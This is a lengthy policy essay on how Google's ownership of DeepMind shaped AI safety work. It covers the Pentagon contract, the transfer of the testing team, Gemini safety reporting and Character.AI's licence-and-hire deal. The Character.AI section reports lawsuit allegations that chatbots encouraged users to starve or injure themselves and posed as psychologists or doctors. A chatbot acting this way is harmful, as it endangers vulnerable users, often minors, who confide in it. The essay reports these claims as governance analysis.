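| 2014 | Acquisition agreement, as Hassabis describes it | Military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology |
| 2018 | Public pledge on autonomous weapons, signed by DeepMind and Hassabis | Taking part in or supporting the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons |
| 2018 | Google's AI principles | Weapons mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms |
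| February 2025 | Google's revised AI principles | No named military use |
| April 2026 | Google's contract with the Pentagon | No lawful use, though it states that certain uses are not intended |

Google wrote its 2018 principles after employees protested against its work on a military contract, which it then dropped. It also withdrew from bidding for a separate $10 billion defence contract. The principles were broader than DeepMind's ban in that they applied to the whole company, but they still allowed Google to sell the armed forces anything except weapons and unlawful surveillance.

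This wider permission eventually covered DeepMind's own work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI researchers, and the combined group now builds Gemini, the models that Google sells. A ban on technology "coming out of DeepMind" became hard to apply to a product that two laboratories had built. Perrigo reported that by April 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the militaries of several countries, including the United States and Israel.

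On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He told Axios that large models were now widely available from many companies and countries, and that "Western democratic values are under threat" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He also said Google could help defend against cyberattacks and biological attacks, and that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

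His point about availability is true but doesn't fully support his conclusion. If armed forces can get good models elsewhere, Google's refusal does less to keep AI out of weapons, but they also have less need for Google's help. And a company can do defensive work on computer security and disease while keeping a ban on weapons, as Google's 2018 principles allowed.

Two months later Hassabis told Perrigo that "Nothing's changed about our principles", saying that Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The new version did keep a test of that kind from the 2018 principles, but it dropped their list of uses that Google would refuse regardless of the benefits.

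Google's promises were next tested in January 2026, when the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic, an independent AI company, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other customers. OpenAI signed a contract that it said protected similar limits. More than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to turn down classified AI work.

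News of Google's own agreement broke on 27 April. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". It names two uses that the technology is not meant for and should not be put to: domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request.

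Google says that selling access to its commercial models on standard industry terms is a responsible way to support national security. That would be more reassuring if Google could monitor this use as it can with ordinary customers. The Pentagon keeps classified networks separate from commercial ones, so Google's staff will probably not see what most users ask the model to do.

It is debatable whether Google has broken the 2018 pledge. Its contract with the Pentagon is not for a weapon, and the statement about human oversight is some evidence of what both sides intended. But the pledge forbade supporting such weapons in any way, and Google gave up its power to prevent its models from being used for them. The 2014 promise is a simpler case because its wording, as Hassabis quotes it, rules out supplying the Pentagon with models that DeepMind's researchers helped to build.

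### Whether trust works better than structure

Hassabis no longer believes in the kind of protection he once tried to negotiate. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's goodwill. He came to think that a governance board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis, and that a charter written years ahead would probably set the wrong limits. He decided it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and be involved when a safety question came up.

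Google's experience gives him some support. In 2019 the company set up an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI, including on military work. It cancelled the council after little more than a week because of an outcry over several members (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). The 2014 ban also illustrates his worry about fixed lines. Read strictly, it would have stopped DeepMind from helping an army's doctors detect an engineered virus, which few people would want to forbid.

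Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, drew the opposite conclusion from the Pentagon contract and left the company on 9 June 2026. Before Google signed, he had written a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff looked at it, Turner writes, but senior staff never answered him, and Google signed a few weeks later. He asks of Hassabis, "what has his seat produced?" Turner could find no binding concession in the contract to employees who had raised ethical concerns.

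Turner also argues that a pledge is useful only if people keep it when doing so requires sacrifice. If its signatories stay while their company sells unrestricted AI to an army that wants autonomous weapons, he writes, everyone who bargains with them later will expect them to give way again. He thinks they should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say why they no longer stand by it, or resign.

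Turner partly concedes a gap in his evidence, which is that nobody can observe the contract Google would have signed without Hassabis, and it may have been worse. More boldly, he guesses from the contract's lack of binding limits that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had publicly backed Anthropic in court, never threatened to leave. But Dean could have made the threat and failed, since the Pentagon was demanding the same freedom from every supplier.

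Internal review also seems to have stopped one project. In February 2026 Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry had been successful. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, which had seen internal records, reported that the decision followed an ethics review. This is better evidence for Hassabis's view than any of his interviews. But the project had an obvious link to weapons, and under a contract for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon does not have to bring each new use to Google for review.

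Ownership alone does not explain what Google did, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a parent company, yet one refused and the other signed. But belonging to Google changed the risks of refusing. Google sells cloud services across the government and was fighting competition cases the government had brought against it. An independent DeepMind would have had neither worry, though it might have needed the Pentagon's money more.

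The failures of Google's boards and panels are good evidence that a company drops voluntary oversight when it becomes inconvenient. They are weaker evidence against binding structures than Hassabis suggests, because the known arrangements were not binding. Google could close the health panel and cancel the advisory council at will, and the 2018 term sheet never became a contract.

The bar on military use is the harder case for both men, because it apparently was a binding contract and Hassabis was in a position to defend it. Nobody with the right to enforce it is known to have tried. Hassabis says he changed his mind about the world, and there is no reason to doubt him. But the founders had asked for the bar in writing so that it would not depend on what anyone at Google later thought, and it lasted only as long as the founder who negotiated it still wanted it.

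Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually laws. His proposal to Hassabis was more modest. Dean, as chief scientist, would have appointed an advisory body of seven senior staff, and Google's leaders could have overruled it as long as they disclosed this in a yearly report to the company's AI employees. This arrangement would have made a bad decision more embarrassing but still relied on one trusted person inside Google.

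Hassabis still supports some outside review. In 2026 he called for an American standards body for the most advanced AI, with which companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on his proposal, considers this much better than nothing but argues that the body would need a government regulator above it. It compares the arrangement to FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulating organisation, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reviewing a model before release would also not settle what customers may do with it afterwards, which Google's employees and the Pentagon had disagreed about.

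## How moving a safety team changes its access and independence

No known term of Google's purchase of DeepMind fixed where DeepMind's safety staff would work, so Google could reorganise them without breaking a known promise. In 2024 it moved responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind to put them closer to the models. In 2026 it decided to move about 90 people who test those models from DeepMind to the division that handles lobbying.

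### What a team's place decides

Moving a safety team to another division can leave developers less time to fix the problems it finds, even if nobody refuses it access. Developers save a model in successive versions, called checkpoints, and a new one may behave differently from the last. Suppose they finish a checkpoint 28 days before launch, and testing whether it would help someone make a biological weapon takes 14 days. A tester in the same laboratory can start that day, which leaves the developers two weeks to fix what she finds. If she works in another division and waits 12 days for access, they have two days, and a serious finding would mean postponing the launch or ignoring her.

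She also needs someone with the power to postpone it. At DeepMind that power lay at least partly with the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group. Its co-chairs are the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice-president for responsibility, Helen King, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, a short document on how the company built and tested an image generator, says the council reviews test results before a launch "to make release decisions". It adds that specialised teams run some of the tests independently of the developers.

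The council judges projects against Google's AI principles, so Google can change the council's standard without changing the council itself. It did this in February 2025, when it dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from those principles.

Whoever sets a tester's pay and budget can discourage her without overruling her. If her manager's bonus depends on a June launch, she knows a finding that delays it until August will be unwelcome. This is a good reason to keep testers out of the developers' chain of command, as Uber did when it rebuilt its safety department after the Tempe crash. But testers who are far from the developers hear less about what the next model will do, so making them more independent may also reduce their access.

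### From the merger to Hassabis's departure as chief executive

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI team in its research division. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that pooling talent and computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help them build systems more safely. Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Responsible-AI research stayed in Google Research, under a different executive, instead of joining the new unit.

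Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers had much less freedom to do pure science after the merger because Google's future now depended heavily on the laboratory's success. The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind* reports that Google later gave DeepMind the team behind the Gemini app. That made the laboratory responsible for a mass-market product.

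In April 2024, a year after the merger, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google's responsible-AI research teams would move from Google Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, a central group where Google was investing more in AI testing. One of them was probably Responsible Innovation, a team of about 30. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that 90% of the team's staff went to Trust and Safety, which is part of global affairs, Google's lobbying division. So Google already had some AI testers in that division two years before it moved DeepMind's testers there.

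On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu wrote that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. He also wrote that his "primary focus" was delivering the plans for Gemini and that DeepMind had to operate "with absolute intention and velocity".

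Google was in a hurry by then. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's neglect of coding abilities, and some of Axios's sources partly blamed low morale, so the delays are not evidence of caution.

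*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Fortune, 2026) reports that DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Several feared that the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

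The loss of Hassabis's day-to-day authority is hard to date. 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务* quotes his biographer, Mallaby, as saying that Kavukcuoglu had been running DeepMind's research for quite some time and that Google had only made this official. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) likewise cites a source who said Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases. If they are right, comparing DeepMind's safety work before and after August 2026 would reveal little about how much Hassabis's presence had mattered. As chairman, he can still take an objection to Google's leaders, whose trust he had chosen to rely on, but someone else now runs Gemini's development.

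### The transfer to global affairs

About three weeks later, news broke that King's AI responsibility team would also leave DeepMind. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that Google planned to transfer the roughly 90 people in early September as part of a wider reorganisation.

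The team tests whether Google's models would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how people use chatbots and how the chatbots affect them psychologically.

Some of the staff objected, fearing that the move would compromise their independence and make threats harder to detect, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Journal's reporting. They said they might not know which research questions to ask if they had less access to the work of Gemini's developers. A few asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down.

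These predictions came from staff who had not yet moved, so they do not establish that the transfer did harm. But the staff knew better than anyone how much their work depended on contact with the developers. Google's refusals overrode the wishes of staff who thought they would do better work in DeepMind, but letting them go there would have shrunk the team that tests for weapons risks.

Google said "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products. This is plausible, since Trust and Safety was already in global affairs. But in 2024 Google had wanted such teams close to the models, and it did not explain in its statement why this had become less important.

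Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that King gave staff more specific assurances. She said the team's work would not change and that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also said Google would continue to support publishing the team's research.

| What matters | Inside DeepMind | In global affairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
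| Reporting line | King, a DeepMind vice-president | King, within the division that handles lobbying and public policy |
| Access to unreleased models | Same laboratory as the developers | King says access will continue |
| Say over launches | King co-chaired the council that makes release decisions | Unclear whether she keeps that seat |
| Pay and budget | Presumably set within DeepMind | Same headcount and computing resources, according to King; who decides pay is unclear |

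Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary, reports that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security stayed in DeepMind. If so, Google has roughly separated the people who make its models safer from some of those who test them. The testers no longer work under an executive whose main task is to deliver Gemini. Many industries separate their inspectors in this way.

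But global affairs staff have to persuade governments that Google's models need no stricter rules, and a published finding that Gemini can help a terrorist would make that harder. The team may therefore face less pressure to finish tests quickly and more pressure over what it publishes. If it regularly published papers that were awkward for Google, that would be good evidence that King's assurance on publishing had held.

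No case of a test being refused or a paper being blocked had become public by early December. Google has continued to issue model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the official index, dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October 2026 and the one for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash to 5 November. These are update dates, so they do not show whether the cards were public when the models were released. Three months is also too short for much damage to become visible, especially if the damage is that testers no longer think to ask certain questions.

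### Gemini's safety reports

Model cards are indirect evidence of how carefully a company tests its models, because a company can test well and publish late. At best, Google appears to have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro well and published its model card late.

Google made that model free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 but published nothing about its safety tests, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 3 April, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week after first saying this, it still had not published a model card. At a summit in Seoul the previous May, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about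 its risk assessments.

The first card was six pages long, and an AI governance expert quoted in Fortune called it "meager". Google soon expanded it. By July it had 17 pages, with eight on severe risks and half a page on outside testing, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). In the May card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google DeepMind promised a full technical report only once per model family. It later published one for Gemini 2.5 that discussed the family's safety evaluations. The expert worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for specialised versions of a model, which can behave very differently from the original.

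Outside testing was late too. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, only after releasing it. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google clearly departed from the spirit of its promises, but whether it broke their exact terms is more debatable, because a promise to report on a model does not necessarily set a deadline.

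Google moved its responsible-AI researchers alongside its model developers almost a year before it failed to publish the model card on time. It did not move the AI responsibility team away from the developers until long after that. Working close to the developers therefore did not ensure prompt reporting.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report on severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains how staff chose the weapons scenarios they tested and acknowledges that their estimates of harm are "highly uncertain". The report was more useful than the six-page card, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was disappointed that Google did not name the outside testers. He argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release and write their fuller reports later.

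By 2026, Google was releasing new versions of its smaller Flash models in quick succession. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card refers readers to the 3.6 card for much of its safety content. This avoids repetition when two models are nearly the same, but readers have to trust Google's judgement that they are.

### Who decides when a model passes

Google's Frontier Safety Framework describes how the company assesses its most capable models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions, from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. All four predate the responsibility team's transfer.

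The framework is built on "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds lower "tracked" levels that require earlier attention to some risks, including weapons of mass destruction. It also requires Google to assess a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Google may skip this assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The free public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro probably wouldn't qualify.

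Other provisions leave Google a lot of discretion. Each critical level has an "alert threshold" set some way below it. When a model reaches this threshold, staff must analyse how close the model is to the critical level. If they conclude that it is still far away and that the risk is acceptable, they may move the threshold. This is more defensible than moving a pass mark after seeing the results, because the threshold only triggers a closer look and the critical level doesn't change. But outsiders would need to know how often Google has moved its thresholds, and in which direction.

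Google may also consider other companies' models when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If a competitor's public model already gives substantial help with cyberattacks and has few safeguards, Google could reason that releasing a similar model would add little risk. That is sensible for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

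### Competition or ownership

A company without a parent could adopt the same provision for the same reason, and Google was not the only company whose safety reporting was thin in 2025. Fortune reported that OpenAI, which has no parent, declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta, which builds its models in-house, released a model card for Llama 4 that was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. A comparison of three companies in one spring can't settle the matter, but it suggests that competition between them contributed more to Google's late and meagre card than its ownership of DeepMind did.

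DeepMind's engineers described constant crunch time, and in August 2026 Pichai wrote to them that "We have to accelerate all this work". In principle, Google's ownership should have eased this pressure. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do well without it because it also has its own chips, cloud service and applications. Waiting was therefore less risky for DeepMind than for an independent laboratory.

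Ownership is a better explanation for the transfer of the responsibility team, which Blueprint for Free Speech describes as part of DeepMind's broader integration with Google. An independent DeepMind would not have had to fit its testers into the structure of a much larger company, and its own chief executive would have decided where to put them, though it too could have put them under its head of public policy.

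### What the safety teams gained from Google

Testing for dangerous abilities takes a lot of computing power. The framework calls for testers to give a model the tools and extra computation that a determined user might add, since a model that fails at a task unaided may succeed with them. Google makes its own chips and can supply that computing power more easily than a startup could. It also runs trial break-ins against the security systems that protect the models from theft. An independent DeepMind would have had to build such systems itself.

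Google's size has also brought more people to the work. The responsibility team had 90 people, three times as many as Responsible Innovation had, and DeepMind gained more staff from Google Research in 2024. Google (2026) describes rules and tests that apply across the company, including to its work on robots and AI agents. Such rules can cover products that DeepMind does not build, though Google's own account does not establish how well the tests work.

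The clearest example of influence is Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, after the sale. His team warned in 2021 that language models could spread false information and lead people to trust the models as if they were human. He later argued that training an AI to win users' approval will teach it to flatter them, because flattery is the most efficient way to get approval. According to Huxiu, this research influenced how Google trains Gemini, and DeepMind's staff also use his team's framework for weighing the interests of users, developers and society. Gabriel could have published the same ideas at a university, but he would have had much less chance of changing such a widely used product.

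He also worked in the laboratory that trains Gemini. The responsibility team studies some of the same effects on users, and it will now have to persuade the same developers while working in another division.

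## What happens to safety work when a buyer hires the staff and leaves the company

In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer hires the startup's staff but leaves the startup with the product, its users and any legal troubles. By contrast, when Google moved DeepMind's testers to another division, it still employed them and remained responsible for the models they tested. Google made a licence-and-hire deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate historical or invented characters. Parents' lawsuits and a bankruptcy have since put much of that company's history on record.

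### How the deal works

The buyer chooses which founders and researchers to hire, and pays the startup for a licence to its technology. The startup can pass much of the money on to its investors, who might otherwise object to losing the people they backed. The licence is typically non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using the technology and license it to others. The startup still runs the product, so an injured user would normally sue the startup.

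Microsoft, Amazon and Google each made such a deal within five months in 2024, and Fortune (2024) called the method a new blueprint for large technology companies. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* gives the price of Microsoft's deal, and *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*, by Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau, gives the price of Google's.

| | Inflection and Microsoft | Adept and Amazon | Character.AI and Google |
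| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 19 March 2024 | June 2024 | 2 August 2024 |
| Reported price | $650 million | Not announced | $2.7 billion |
| Who left | The chief executive and most employees | Co-founders and some staff | Both founders and dozens of staff |
| What stayed | The chatbot Pi and the company's own models | The company and its software agents | The chatbot service and its users |

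By the summer of 2025, companies had made at least six such deals, often leaving the startups struggling to survive, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

In Grossman and Hart's terms, the startup keeps residual control of its product, so its managers can still delay a release or close a dangerous feature without asking the buyer. But after a licence-and-hire deal, they may have lost the people who understood the model well enough to advise them. At Cruise, by contrast, the safety chief had the expertise to judge a relaunch, but GM had the power to cancel it. A buyer that only licenses the technology and hires the staff also has less reason than an owner to help, because a scandal would mainly damage another company's brand.

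### Inflection and Adept

Inflection's chief executive was Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and set up DeepMind's health review panel. In July 2023 Inflection, Microsoft and five other companies promised the White House that they would test their AI systems before release, partly with outside experts. Eight months later most of Inflection's staff worked for Microsoft. Inflection still had its promise to keep, but far fewer people to carry it out. The promise was voluntary, so users of Pi, Inflection's chatbot, could not have enforced it.

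How much this mattered depends on what Inflection did next. A company that stops building new models has less pre-release testing to do, although people still confide in the old chatbot. The number of departures alone is also a poor measure of the effect on safety work, because Inflection might have lost almost none of that work or nearly all of it, depending on whether the few people who had tested Pi stayed.

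Adept's deal probably put fewer members of the public at risk, because the company was developing software that carries out office tasks, not a chatbot that millions of teenagers used for companionship. Its business customers could also stop using the product if nobody maintained it. The published terms of a deal matter less here than whether anyone is still responsible for fixing the product.

### Character.AI before and after the deal

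Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on chatbots at Google before founding Character.AI in November 2021. By March 2023, investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user in Florida, dies by suicide |
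| 2 August 2024 | Google announces its deal with Character.AI |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI, its founders and Google |
| December 2024 | The Texas attorney general announces an investigation |
| October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| 7 January 2026 | A court filing shows that the defendants have agreed to settle Garcia's case |
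| 8 January 2026 | Date of Kentucky's complaint against the company and its founders |
| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

Setzer died five months before the deal, so the founders' departure cannot have contributed to his death. The Information reported that some employees had also worried before the deal about how the chatbots were affecting children. If managers failed to act on those worries, the startup's safety culture was already weak before the founders left.

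Some of the later allegations concern the period after the deal. Kentucky's complaint describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). It also alleges that chatbots called themselves psychologists or doctors, and that some imitated characters from children's programmes such as Bluey and Sesame Street (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). No court is known to have ruled on these claims. Even if true, they do not show that the deal made the chatbots worse, because Garcia's lawsuit described serious harm from before the founders left.

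Character.AI adopted its strictest known limit, ending open-ended chats for minors, after its founders left. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling this step "more conservative than our peers". The limit hurt the business because so many of its users were young. In September 2024 the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, had told staff that user growth was slowing partly because children were going back to school.

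A company that has lost its founders can still tighten its rules, even to its own disadvantage. But Character.AI did so a year after Garcia sued and ten months after Texas began investigating, so legal pressure is a likelier cause than the change of management. In 2026 it announced more measures, including closer monitoring of conversations and help for users who mention suicide. Oberoi could not reproduce the alleged behaviour that October, but one journalist's trial is weak evidence about a service with millions of users.

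The deal's effect on the technology is easier to trace. Character.AI had built its own language models, and Shazeer was among the people who best understood them. By mid-2025 the company had stopped building its own. Its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it relied more than ever on models that other companies had published for anyone to use, such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

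When a company changes the model behind a chatbot, many of its old safety test results go out of date. If staff had found that the company's own model, playing a sympathetic friend, reliably stopped a role-play when a user mentioned suicide, they would have to repeat the test on a DeepSeek model, which might continue under the same instructions. Character.AI trained the outside models further for its own purposes, so it still had some influence over their behaviour. But it had not chosen their original training data, and it had lost many of the researchers who could have investigated a strange result.

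Character.AI was also short of money. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to bankruptcy filings reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It cut computing costs to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, partly by using other companies' models and cheaper chips. It also cut staff. Revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and in August 2026 the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

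Colin Adams, chief executive at the time of the bankruptcy, wrote that Character.AI had struggled with profitability "at all times", so the deal did not create this problem. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed legal costs in its filings but conceded that the business was unsustainable even without them. Without Google's money, it might have failed sooner. An outright purchase by Google would have been a fairer test of how ownership affects safety work, because Google could have paid for that work and would have had to answer for the chatbots under its own name.

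### Whether Google was responsible

Google responded to the lawsuits by saying that it and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies". Its spokesperson, José Castañeda, said Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. Google did not own Character.AI, but "unrelated" is hard to reconcile with a $2.7 billion deal and the rehiring of two founders who had worked on chatbots at Google.

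Garcia's lawyers argued that Google had contributed to the technology and knew of its dangers. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the claims against Google. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case. Google had left the company's shares with their owners, but that was not enough to get the claims dismissed.

The case ended before anyone tested the argument at trial. Character.AI, both founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST,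 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google paid.

A settlement creates no precedent, so buyers still do not know how much of a startup's liability they take on when they hire its staff. The risk to founders is clearer, because Garcia and Kentucky both sued Shazeer and De Freitas personally, and taking jobs at Google did not remove them from either case.

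### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

The best figures on departures after an acquisition come from J. Daniel Kim, a management scholar at Wharton, who used US Census records that match employees to employers. He compared workers who joined a company through its purchase of a startup with the company's regular hires. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience, as Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*.

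Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, attributes the gap to the workers' lack of choice. Ordinary hires chose to work for the large company, but most of a startup's employees have no say in whether it is sold, so many end up at a company they would never have applied to. An earlier draft, *Predictable Exodus* (2019), treats acquired workers as almost randomly assigned to their new employer, which makes comparing them with ordinary hires more informative than comparing people who had chosen different jobs.

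Which workers are acquired is not fully random, since a buyer chooses which startups to buy and may want some employees more than others. Employment records like these usually do not show whether a worker resigned or lost her job. Kim measured departures, not accidents, so his study supports a claim about safety only if safety work depends on what particular people know.

A safety test can become ineffective when the people who know the reason for it leave. Suppose a chatbot company tests every new model with a simulated conversation that lasts 90 minutes. One tester knows that the test is this long because a model once behaved well for an hour and then began to lose track of its safety instructions. She never wrote this down because everyone on her team remembered it. After she leaves, a new manager sees a slow and expensive test that no model has failed for a year, and shortens it to ten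 minutes. The test is still in the written programme, but it is now too short to catch the fault it was meant to find.

Kim's rates give a rough estimate of how much sharing such knowledge helps. If only one acquired worker knows the reason for a test, the company has a 33% chance of losing that knowledge within a year. If three know it and decide independently whether to leave, the chance that all three leave is 0.33³, or about 4%. For three ordinary hires, it would be 0.12³, or about 0.2%.

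But colleagues do not decide independently whether to stay. In *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*, Kim (2024) lists founder departures and forced integration or relocation among the main influences on that decision. A licence-and-hire deal begins with the founders leaving. The buyer then recruits the people who know most about the technology, often all at once, so three people who share a piece of knowledge are likely to receive offers together.

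Kim's percentages do not apply directly to these deals. Staff who accept the buyer's offer chose to join it, so they are more like his ordinary hires. Those who stay at the startup had no say in the deal, and they now work for a company with new leaders and different plans. Many Character.AI employees later quit because they doubted the company would survive. Their reason differs from the mismatch Kim describes, but the startup still loses their knowledge.

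The buyer may also lose the people it hired. Shazeer now works at OpenAI, according to Dupré. Aurora did better with Uber's self-driving unit because the head of safety, the written framework and the work all went to the same company. Google and Character.AI separated the people from the product, so even if Google had kept everyone it hired, Character.AI's users would not have benefited.

### What competition authorities examined

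Authorities review mergers because a company may buy a rival to weaken competition. By August 2024, many people in the technology industry were calling licence-and-hire deals acquisitions in everything but name, and OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) noted that the deals avoided the usual regulatory process. American companies must report large purchases of shares or assets before completing them, but job offers and a non-exclusive licence generally count as neither.

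The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff. It asked for comments in April 2024, opened an inquiry that July and gave its decision on 4 September. Under British law, a deal can count as a merger only if two "enterprises" have stopped being distinct. Microsoft had bought no shares, so the CMA had to decide whether a group of employees could be an enterprise.

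The CMA decided that the deal counted as a merger it could review, according to its official summary, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. By hiring the core team, Microsoft had acquired "the collective know-how" behind Inflection's earlier work, and this alone might be enough, as quoted in Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval*. The CMA also took the licence and the other arrangements into account.

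The CMA then considered whether there was a realistic prospect that the merger would substantially reduce competition, and cleared it. According to CRA's *CMA clear Microsoft’s hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review*, the CMA found plenty of competition among developers of large general-purpose models and judged that Inflection's products put little pressure on competitors. Safety was not among these grounds. A competition authority could in principle consider safety as part of a product's quality if companies competed for customers by being safer. But it would still assess whether customers had lost a safer choice, not whether enough people remained to look after Pi's existing users.

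This test can also clear the deals that leave users worst off. A startup that is running out of money and losing customers is a weak competitor, so its loss does little harm to competition. Such a startup is also the least able to replace its safety staff.

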